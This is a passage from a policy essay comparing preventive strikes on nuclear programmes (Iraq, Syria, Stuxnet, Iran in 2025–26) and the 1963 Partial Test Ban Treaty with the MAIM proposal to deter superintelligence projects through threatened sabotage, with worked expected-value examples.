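Secrecy probably helped. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018, and Syria bulldozed the ruins and denied having built a reactor, so neither government had to respond to a public humiliation. Syria is not known to have built another reactor. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) suggests that a country at such an early stage may decide that rebuilding is too expensive and may struggle to find another supplier.

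### Stuxnet

Sabotage can harm a nuclear programme without an open attack. Around 2009 and 2010, malicious software called Stuxnet damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Journalists and researchers widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted responsibility.

Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. In 2012, the New York Times reported that internal American estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years, but some experts doubted this because Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing. American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on US banks, which may have been retaliation.

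The 2015 nuclear deal restricted Iran's nuclear programme more than Stuxnet did. Under the deal, Iran put about two thirds of its installed centrifuges into storage, shipped out most of its enriched uranium and accepted closer inspection. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%, close to the 90% normally used in weapons.

### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. On 22 June, the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. American officials later estimated a delay of about two years, while a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency report estimated a few months. The estimates may differ partly because they measure different things. Rebuilding an enrichment industry could take years, but a government that still had highly enriched uranium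 might need much less time to make one bomb.

Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American air base in Qatar. The fighting stopped after 12 days, but in February 2026 Trump said Iran had restarted its nuclear programme. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

Iran's retaliation did much more damage this time. It attacked American allies in the region and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a global fuel crisis. By November, the US Defense Department estimated that it had spent $48.3 billion on the war. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reported that the war was draining American military stocks. Much of the economic harm fell on countries that had no part in the decision to attack, so the strikes themselves created an externalized risk.

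Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that officials and nuclear experts thought the strikes had slowed the programme significantly without eliminating it. The main uncertainty is Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. The agency cannot establish how much remains or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

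Ynet cites an assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security that 265 to 287 kg of uranium may be buried at Isfahan and up to 80 kg at Fordow. US intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow access point. Most of the uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so moving it would not require large vehicles.

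On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026, the agency still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes the Bushehr power plant, which inspectors visited in September 2026, as the only site they have inspected since June 2025, but other accounts say Iran also opened undamaged sites. Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss resuming inspections while Trump was threatening further attacks, but that it was firmly committed to resuming them when conditions allowed. Murphy's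 *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

Iran's intentions are hard to judge. It insists its nuclear programme is peaceful, while the IAEA and Western governments say it had an organized weapons programme until 2003. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggests that the war may be strengthening Iran's case for building a bomb. The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts* reports that Western officials think a secret weapons effort is more likely than before the first strikes, but the account is second-hand and does not show that Iran has decided to build a bomb.

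Israel's leaders think military action should be considered before Iran rebuilds its missiles and air defences, while the White House reportedly hopes sanctions will work, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to present Katz with Iran assessment*. If Israel's view prevails, the earlier strikes will have achieved only a delay before further strikes.

### What a larger set of cases shows

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected all the cases they could find since 1941 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), they analysed the cases up to 2000 and found that states are more likely to attack or consider it if the two states have fought before, if the one developing nuclear weapons is highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies diverge. In 2020, another team reran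 the paper's data and code and got the same result for past violent conflict.

The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. But Fuhrmann also writes that the likely military consequences helped dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and that fear of condemnation helped dissuade India from bombing a Pakistani enrichment plant. Attacks are so rare that a statistical test could easily miss such effects.

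In their 2012 article, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the media implied, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with Iran. Israel and Iran then attacked each other directly in 2024, so the 2025 strikes fit the pattern Fuhrmann and Kreps had found.

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined the effects of 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks did less, because they often missed or the attackers did not know where the important facilities were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, some Iraqi sites escaped because the United States did not know they existed. The finding about peacetime attacks rests on very few cases, since in a 2012 article Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only the raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria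 in 2007 as peacetime strikes.

Simply comparing the nuclear programmes that were bombed with those that were not exaggerates the effect of bombing, because attackers choose targets they think they can destroy. Fuhrmann describes serious plans or proposals to attack programmes in China, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa that were never carried out, and all six countries ended up with nuclear weapons. Iraq and Syria were bombed and never got them, but they were the easy targets. Ending Iraq's later effort also took a war and years of inspections.

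### Whether strikes deter anyone else

Delaying one nuclear programme is different from deterring others. If a strike deters other states, those that see it should decide not to start a programme or should give up the one they have.

Syria is the clearest test of whether such strikes deter other countries, and they did not deter it. Syria had seen Israel destroy Iraq's Osirak reactor, but about 20 years later it secretly began building a reactor of its own. Iran also seems to have learned to protect its programme instead of abandoning it. Fuhrmann and Kreps suggest that Iran spread out its facilities because of what happened to Iraq and Syria.

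Libya is the best evidence that attacking one country can persuade others to give up their weapons programmes. It agreed to abandon its own in December 2003, nine months after the United States invaded Iraq. Iran's organized weapons work also stopped that year. But Libya had been talking to Western governments for years because it wanted relief from sanctions, and Iran lost one of its main reasons to want a bomb when the invasion removed Saddam Hussein. If fear played a part, it was fear of invasion, which is a much larger threat than an air raid. The effect may not have lasted either. After NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, North Korea cited his disarmament as a mistake.

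Threats can also help to produce an agreement with the target itself. William Perry, the US defence secretary in 1994, later said that US officials had been "prepared to risk a war" over North Korea's programme that year. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for aid, so the effect of the threat is hard to separate from that of the offer. The deal collapsed within a decade, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

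Fear of attack may have deterred more states from pursuing nuclear programmes than is known, since those states would have had little reason to say so. Still, the known cases are better evidence that strikes lead other states to hide and disperse their facilities than that strikes lead them to stop.

### What made a strike workable

Israel's two peacetime raids succeeded under conditions that Iran did not offer in 2025.

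| | Iraq, 1981 | Syria, 2007 | Iran, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | One reactor | One reactor | Several sites, some deep underground |
| Visibility | Built openly by France | Disguised, but above ground | One enrichment plant at an unknown location |
| Uranium or plutonium close to weapons grade | About 12 kg of French reactor fuel | None known | About 441 kg of uranium |
| Ability to rebuild | Needed foreign suppliers | Needed foreign suppliers | Had its own experts and industry |
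| Retaliation | None | None | Missile attacks |

Destroying a reactor before it starts can close off the plutonium route for years, because a reactor is large, slow to build and hard to hide. Enriched uranium is much easier to move, and centrifuge plants can fit underground. The raid on Osirak did not destroy the enriched fuel that France had already delivered, and in 1990 Iraq began a crash effort to turn its reactor fuel into a bomb.

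Foreign suppliers can turn a short delay into a long one by not rebuilding what was destroyed. France did not rebuild Iraq's Osirak reactor, even though Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay for the work. Iran no longer depended on foreign suppliers in this way.

Retaliation matters most between rivals that can hurt each other equally. In 1984, India and Pakistan each considered attacking the other's nuclear sites. Because each had sites the other could reach, they signed an agreement in 1988 not to attack them. They have exchanged lists of the covered sites every year since 1992.

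Better bombs or intelligence can only partly solve the problem of when to strike. Kreps and Fuhrmann found that the successful attacks came well before a weapon was imminent. At that stage, international law gives an attack the least support, and the evidence that a country wants a bomb is usually weakest. A state that waits for proof may be too late to stop its rival from making and hiding the material for a bomb, but an early strike may give a hesitant government a reason to build one.

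## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

Attacks on nuclear programmes usually bought only a delay, and some may have strengthened the target's resolve. A believable threat might work better, because nobody would have to carry it out. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that great powers threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They call the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because the other could still destroy it.

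### How the threat is supposed to work

The proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that controlled it alone might be able to overpower every rival, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons, while one that lost control of it might get everyone killed. Either outcome threatens the survival of the state's rivals, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect those rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

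Under the proposal, a worried state would escalate in steps, starting with spying and covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the other side a chance to back down, and each further step shows that the attacker is willing to go further.

The proposal includes several measures meant to prevent escalation. States would discuss which projects they consider intolerable and accept inspections. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack killed fewer people, and leave them unfortified, so that each side's AI projects stayed open to attack.

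MAD works differently, because the punishment comes after an attack. Tan writes the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile as

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where I is the cost of striking, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons first. If I is negligible, an attacker with an even chance of success needs a prize as large as the damage it risks, and one with a 10% chance needs a prize nine times as large. Tan argues that an AI race has no such brake, because a loser could not retaliate against a winner that dominated it completely. MAIM tries to supply the missing penalty before anyone wins.

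Michael Mazarr, a researcher at the think tank RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAD kept the peace because striking first was futile, whereas MAIM depends on states being ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) had already answered similar criticism in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They agree that MAIM is closer to preemption than to retaliation, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They ask only that MAIM hold for some years, until states can verify each other's restraint. The comparison with Iran is less encouraging now than it was in September 2025, because a second war has since left Iran's enriched uranium unaccounted for.

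### A forecast and a policy

MAIM can mean either a forecast that states will sabotage any rival that gets close to superintelligence, or a policy under which states should keep their projects vulnerable and make the threats orderly. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complained in April 2025 that the original paper did not make clear whether MAIM was a forecast or a policy. A commenter who defended the paper agreed that it could have been clearer.

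Oscar Delaney later put numbers on the forecast. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers a case in which the United States leads and China feels threatened:

- There is a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months.
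- If that happens too, there is a 60% chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war.

Multiplying these three probabilities gives about 25%. They are one analyst's guesses, but they show how a forecast can be unlikely even when each of its steps is fairly likely.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that neither government has begun to act as the forecast predicts. Mazarr wrote early in the year that American officials assumed they were ahead and would stay there, while most reports said Chinese experts expected a gradual competition. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that Chen's main concern was social stability, followed by cyber threats, and that he did not mention human extinction. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke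 (2026) adds that Beijing sees calls to slow AI down as an attempt to hold China back.

Leaders' willingness to risk war over AI could change quickly. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that preventive war is less likely for now because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, but that they might risk nuclear war if they could see a rival's AI improving itself explosively. It cites the Cuban missile crisis as a precedent.

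Critics warn that MAIM could start a war by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, and that without MAIM states would attack each other in a less orderly way. That is a good reply if their forecast is right. But if states would otherwise have left each other's data centres alone, a policy of threatening them creates much of the danger it is supposed to manage.

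### Recognizing the danger in time

For a threat of sabotage to deter an AI project, both states have to recognize the same red line, and the state making the threat has to notice in time when its rival crosses it. The sabotage has to be likely to work, and the rival has to believe it will happen. The rival also needs some assurance that it won't be sabotaged if it respects the line.

Hendrycks would draw the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human help. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI, argues that this is too late. Abecassis thinks a recursion could go from acceptable work to a decisive advantage before anyone responded. AI already does part of the research, and its share could grow so smoothly that no single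 step would seem to justify an attack. Moving the line earlier, to the models that make a recursion possible, doesn't help much, because developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and a model that is good at ordinary programming is probably good at AI research too.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that limit lies. This argument seems right for a single dramatic act, such as shutting down a power grid, but it is less convincing for a gradual change, where each side can sincerely believe it has not yet gone too far.

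Detection is even harder. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, points out that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that cost much less to develop than its American counterparts. Development is also spread over many laboratories, and spying to monitor a rival is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its work.

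Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistakes this for a race to superintelligence and attacks. In the other, American spies miss a new design and China wins the race. If each side fears that the other is about to attack, both have a reason to attack first.

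Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. Abecassis calls this circular, since a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Espionage may offer a way out, because it probably already reveals enough to support a rough threat, which might win some access. But inspectors would also need to know what to look for. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a nuclear treaty measured neutrons to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system is dangerous.

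### Whether the attack would work and the rival would believe in it

Abecassis argues that sabotage would probably only slow a project down. Developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Hardware is spread over many sites, so even an attack like Stuxnet would probably miss much of it. In the war games Abecassis had seen by April 2025, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed AI development in both countries but never stopped it.

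Hendrycks and Khoja think AI is more vulnerable than this. The most advanced systems depend on data centres that are too large and too hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A state could fix these weaknesses, but that would take time and money away from the race.

Both sides may be right about different periods. A few huge data centres with poor security are easy targets, but a state that took the threat seriously would protect them first, much as Iran protected its nuclear sites after Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor.

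The rival must also believe that the attack will come. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore accept a risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war. According to Mazarr, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack could block it, so the threat might encourage states to rush to finish first.

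Hendrycks and Khoja answer that ideas about what justifies an attack can change. MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they expect governments to accept sabotage as self-defence once they understand the stakes. The ladder also helps, because a state's threat to take a large step is more believable after it has taken several small ones. But each step gives the rival a reason to retaliate, and a state that fears war may stop before reaching one that would significantly delay the project.

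### What a state gets for complying

A threat gives a state no reason to hold back if it expects an attack anyway. The state also needs to know that its rival will not use the pause to overtake and then crush it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) says foreign governments might most fear "trampling", in which a country uses a decisive advantage in AI to threaten their survival.

A promise not to sabotage states that comply is unlikely to be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance to use superintelligence peacefully, and this distrust is one reason they expect sabotage. The same distrust would apply to a promise of no sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose tying the threats to particular dangerous activities and building up inspections over time. Delaney adds that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits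 on its own AI in return for limits on American AI.

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite policy. The United States and China would each promise not to attack the other's AI projects, and would hide, disperse and fortify their own so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), by two of Mazarr's RAND colleagues, also recommends resilience. Its strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. These plans offer more reassurance than MAIM, but they remove its main restraint, because a data centre fortified against a nervous rival is equally protected if its owner is doing something that could kill everyone.

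### Deterring a state that does not fear catastrophe

A state that ignores the danger of an AI catastrophe will not be deterred by it, but may still value its data centres, which sabotage threatens. In effect, MAIM makes the state bear a risk of its own for using a method whose main danger everyone shares.

How large that private risk must be depends on what the state hopes to win. Suppose it leads by six months, roughly the American lead over China that Wildeford and Delaney described in 2025. The following numbers are invented:

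- A decisive lead is worth 100 to the state, and respecting the red line is worth 0.
- If nobody interferes, racing gives it a 60% chance of a decisive lead.
- Its rival has a 70% chance of detecting the race in time, and an attack then has a 60% chance of working.
- An attack that works destroys data centres worth 10 and delays the project by six months, which wipes out the lead.

The rival has a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) of detecting and sabotaging the project, so racing is worth 0.58 × 60 − 0.42 × 10 = 30.6. The threat cuts the value of racing from 60 to about half that, but the state still races. The table shows what happens if detection and sabotage become much more reliable, or if the delay is only three months and leaves the state with a 30% chance of a decisive lead.

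| Chance of detection | Chance that sabotage works | Delay | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 3 months | 43.2 |
| 70% | 60% | 6 months | 30.6 |
| 95% | 95% | 3 months | 23.9 |
| 95% | 95% | 6 months | −3.2 |

Only the last threat deters. With a six-month delay, the combined chance of detection and successful sabotage has to exceed 86%. With a three-month delay, even certain sabotage would not deter. The attacker could compensate for a lower chance by destroying more, but at 42% the damage would have to exceed 83, nearly as much as the decisive lead is worth. Abecassis also concludes, without using numbers, that if sabotage only delays a project, the threat has to include wider punishment, which makes escalation more likely.

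Three RAND researchers, including Mazarr, made a related objection in 2025, arguing that halting a project is about as bad for a state as having it sabotaged, since it loses the project either way. In the example, complying would then be worth −10, the same as certain sabotage, so racing could never be the worse choice.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be useful without stopping the race, because it can push a state towards less dangerous methods. The example supports them. Suppose a slower method that does not cross the red line gives the state a 40% chance of a decisive lead. That is worth 40, more than the 30.6 it can expect from racing, so even the fairly weak threat would make it switch. It is much easier to steer a reckless state than to stop it. But the rival would still face a 40% chance of being dominated, so it might soon start threatening the slower method too.

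These figures leave out the catastrophe, so they describe a reckless state. A cautious state might value a shared catastrophe at −1,000. If it thought racing had a 10% chance of causing one, the value of racing would fall by 100, from 60 to −40, even without a threat of sabotage. It might still race if it expected its rival to race anyway.

### Who is more afraid of war

The cautious state also has to decide whether to carry out its threat. Suppose it detects a reckless rival racing. If it does nothing, it faces a 60% chance of being dominated, a loss of 100, and a 10% chance of a catastrophe, a loss of 1,000, so its expected loss is 160. An attack with a 60% chance of ending both dangers would reduce this by 96, to 64. If a nuclear war would also mean a loss of 1,000, the attack is worthwhile only if the chance of starting one is below 9.6%.

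Even that limit may be too high, because the attack may only postpone the dangerous work. If a successful attack removes the rival's lead but leaves the 10% chance of catastrophe in place, it saves only 36, and the limit falls to 3.6%.

A reckless rival can exploit this by threatening massive retaliation, which Wildeford and Delaney describe as a risky alternative to giving in to MAIM. The threat does not have to be very believable, since a 10% chance of war would be enough to stop the attack in this example. The cautious side then gives way, like player A in the button game.

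However, a state that dismisses the danger of AI may still fear nuclear war as much as other states do. Leaders have lived with nuclear weapons for decades, whereas an AI catastrophe on that scale has never happened. If the reckless state also fears war, it may not carry out its threat to retaliate, and its indifference to AI risk gives it no advantage in the confrontation, because the advantage then goes to the side that fears war less.

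Indifference to catastrophe also makes a state worse at deterring others. A state that counted only the danger of being dominated would save 36 by attacking, so it would accept at most a 3.6% chance of war, even if the attack ended both dangers. If it also doubted that AI could give anyone a decisive lead, it would have no reason to attack. Judging by the evidence from 2026, both governments may be closer to this kind of state than to the fearful, watchful states that MAIM assumes.

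Threats that carry less risk of war would be easier to believe. Abecassis suggests moving the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to detect than recursive self-improvement, but limiting them would also delay many of AI's benefits. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that the United States should be prepared to threaten to "throttle" China to get an agreement that both countries slow down. They expect China to refuse any deal that would keep it permanently in second place.

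## The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere

In August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty bound bitter rivals to the same rule, and none of the three has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since.

The countries that agreed to the 1963 ban were stopping a worldwide harm. The UN's radiation committee counted 543 atmospheric tests between 1945 and 1980, with a total yield of 440 megatons (Mt), equivalent to 440 million tonnes of TNT (UNSCEAR, 2000, *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*). Unlike the feared ignition of the atmosphere, fallout was certain, and it reached almost everyone. The United States had about 6% of the world's population in 1963, so if its fallout had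 spread evenly, about 94% of the people exposed would have lived in other countries.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Bravo, the first test in its Castle series, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The usual explanation is that they expected one form of lithium in the fuel to be almost inert, but it greatly increased the yield.

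The bomb exploded on a coral reef, and the debris fell as radioactive ash on people downwind. The doses below are UNSCEAR's estimates of external radiation. Those above about 1 Sv were high enough to cause radiation sickness.

| Place | People exposed | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Rongelap Atoll | 67 | 1.9 Sv on average |
| Ailinginae Atoll | 19 | 1.1 Sv on average |
| Rongerik Atoll | 28 American servicemen | 0.8 Sv |
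| Utrik Atoll | 167 | 0.1 Sv on average |
| The Japanese fishing boat Lucky Dragon | 23 | 1.7 to 6 Sv |

The figures for the islanders include 12 unborn children. The Americans took two days to begin moving the islanders to safety. The fishing boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area, which the US Navy had drawn to keep spies away, not to protect people from radiation. One of its crew died that September. The United States paid Japan $2 million the following January, but the exposed islanders received no compensation until the mid-1960s.

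In return for this harm, the United States got a usable weapon sooner. Its first hydrogen device, tested in 1952, needed liquid fuel, while Bravo used a much lighter solid fuel. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* calls Bravo the first deliverable hydrogen device.

India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, responded to Bravo by calling for a halt to testing. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the United States was ahead and that Moscow could catch up by cheating on a halt.

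### Strontium in teeth and carbon in everyone

Nuclear explosions produce strontium-90, a radioactive substance that behaves like calcium in the body. It fell on grass, passed into cows' milk and built up in children's bones and teeth. From 1958, scientists and volunteers in St. Louis, Missouri, collected hundreds of thousands of baby teeth to measure their strontium-90. Children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much of it in their teeth as those born before large-scale testing.

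The teeth showed that fallout was getting into the bodies of children far from any test site, but not how many would become ill. UNSCEAR estimates that the average dose was small, peaking in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts a year, about a twentieth of what people receive from natural sources.

Even a small dose of radiation could cause many deaths if billions of people receive it. Most of the total dose from the tests comes from carbon-14, which explosions create from nitrogen in the air and which takes about 5,700 years to lose half its radioactivity. *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (von Hippel, 2022) starts from a UN estimate that this carbon-14 will eventually expose humanity to a combined dose of 26 million person-sieverts. At a cancer risk of 5% to 20% per sievert, that dose would cause 1.3 to 5.2 million serious illnesses.

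About half of such cancers are fatal. With another 4 million person-sieverts from strontium-90 and similar substances included, the same method gives 0.75 to 3 million deaths. *Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities*, by Norwegian People's Aid, estimates two million or more, which is within this range.

All these estimates assume that risk stays proportional to dose, however small the dose. Nobody can confirm this directly. The estimates also depend on future population and medicine, since 90% of the dose from carbon-14 will come after 2050. Counting only doses received by 2050 reduces the estimate to roughly 170,000 to 660,000 deaths. Nobody will be able to distinguish these deaths from the far larger number of other cancer deaths.

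Some of the people building the bombs understood the danger. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of Soviet hydrogen bombs, calculated in 1958 that carbon-14 from 50 megatons of tests would seriously harm about 330,000 people. He urged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to cancel some of the largest tests. Khrushchev thought the Soviet Union needed them to deter the Americans and said he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to Sakharov. He was reckless about fallout mainly because he worried more about falling behind.

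### A halt that did not last

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban on all tests. According to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003), the talks soon stalled over how to check compliance. The Americans wanted inspections written into the treaty, while the Soviets, who feared spying, wanted to sign first and settle inspections later. France, which had not joined the halt, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The talks broke down later that year after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

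In September 1961, the Soviet Union started testing again, and it carried out 58 atmospheric tests by the end of the year. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962. Breaking the halt therefore gave the Soviets a lead of about seven months in atmospheric testing, though some of the American delay was political. The Americans then matched them, and the world total reached a record 178 tests in 1962.

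Soviet and American tests in 1961 and 1962 had a combined yield of 264 megatons. If deaths are proportional to yield, each year of testing at that pace would eventually have caused about 225,000 to 900,000 deaths. Both countries might have slowed down even without the ban once they had tested their largest designs.

### What a country could check from outside

When the Soviets resumed testing, President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a ban on atmospheric tests alone, which would not need inspections. The Soviets refused. In December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year as part of a complete ban. The Americans wanted more and eventually asked for seven.

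An atmospheric test is hard to hide because its debris drifts across borders, where aircraft can collect it. The Americans discovered the first Soviet test this way in 1949. Sound carries a long way through the ocean, so microphones can pick up underwater tests, and satellites can detect flashes in space. But a contained underground explosion releases almost no fallout, and a small one could look like an earthquake on a seismograph.

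An invented example shows why inspections alone would not have solved this. Suppose seismographs record 100 unexplained tremors in a country in one year, and ten of them are secret tests. Inspectors who visited three sites at random would have a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and seven visits would raise that to 53%. If better instruments could rule out 70 of the earthquakes, three visits would give a 72% chance, so improving the instruments would have helped more than winning the argument over the number of inspections.

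In July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections but accepted a limited ban. Negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty in under two weeks. Sakharov had also urged the Soviet leadership to leave underground tests out of the ban, and this time it followed his advice.

### Testing moves underground

The treaty allowed underground tests as long as they did not spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's territory, according to the National Archives' *Milestone Documents*. Under the treaty, the three countries tested extensively underground, as the yearly counts in *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006* show. The atmospheric figures include a few underwater tests.

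| | Atmospheric, to end of 1963 | Underground, to end of 1963 | Atmospheric, from 1964 | Underground, from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 217 | 132 | 0 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| Total | 457 | 136 | 0 | 1,199 |

They carried out twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. Kennedy had won the Joint Chiefs' support by promising an aggressive underground programme and more money for the weapons laboratories.

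The treaty still had some drawbacks, especially for the Soviet Union, which had little experience of testing underground. Soviet tests fell from 79 in 1962 to nine in 1964. Very large bombs were also impractical to test underground. By UNSCEAR's figures, the average atmospheric test yielded about 0.8 Mt and the average underground test about 0.05 Mt. But both superpowers had already tested bombs larger than they were likely to need, so giving up very large tests was a fairly small concession.

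Underground testing was much safer for the rest of the world, although 32 tests in Nevada leaked radioactivity beyond the site. By the 1990s, the average worldwide radiation dose from atmospheric tests had fallen about 95% from its 1963 peak. But Kimball and Boese point out that the treaty removed the most visible part of the arms race and so weakened public pressure to end the rest of it.

The halt of 1958 had covered every kind of test and collapsed in under three years. The treaty has lasted more than 60 years, probably in large part because each country could see whether its rivals were complying and could still develop weapons by testing underground. Those two conditions seem to make a ban much easier to agree on and keep. However, the treaty may also have lasted because the missile crisis had frightened both leaders and because a signed treaty is harder to abandon than a voluntary halt.

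Detecting a violation also does not always reveal who committed it. In 1979, an American satellite detected a double flash over the southern oceans. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* reports that independent experts have found strong evidence of a nuclear test, probably by Israel with South African help. Both countries had joined the treaty, but no government has officially attributed the flash to a test, and neither country was punished.

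### France and China stay outside

France and China refused to sign the treaty. Both were years behind the superpowers, and China denounced it as a way to protect the existing powers' monopoly. France carried out 46 more atmospheric tests, the last in 1974, and China carried out 22 or 23, depending on the count, between 1964 and 1980.

China carried out its first full-scale hydrogen bomb test in 1967, and France followed in 1968. Each test yielded more than 2 Mt, which would have been difficult and slow to arrange underground. Staying out of the treaty therefore probably helped both countries get hydrogen bombs sooner, though nobody knows by how much. France had less excuse for continuing to test in the atmosphere for so long, because it had already tested underground in Algeria. It moved its Pacific tests underground in 1975.

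French and Chinese atmospheric tests yielded about 31 Mt, or 7% of the total from all countries' atmospheric tests. If deaths are proportional to yield, the French and Chinese tests will eventually kill between 50,000 and 210,000 people. Most of the French fallout drifted over empty ocean, but some reached inhabited islands. Rain brought fallout down on Tahiti after a test in July 1974.

The three original parties did not resume atmospheric testing in response. They were far ahead and could learn most of what they needed from underground tests, so the hold-outs' gains did not threaten them enough to make resuming such tests worthwhile.

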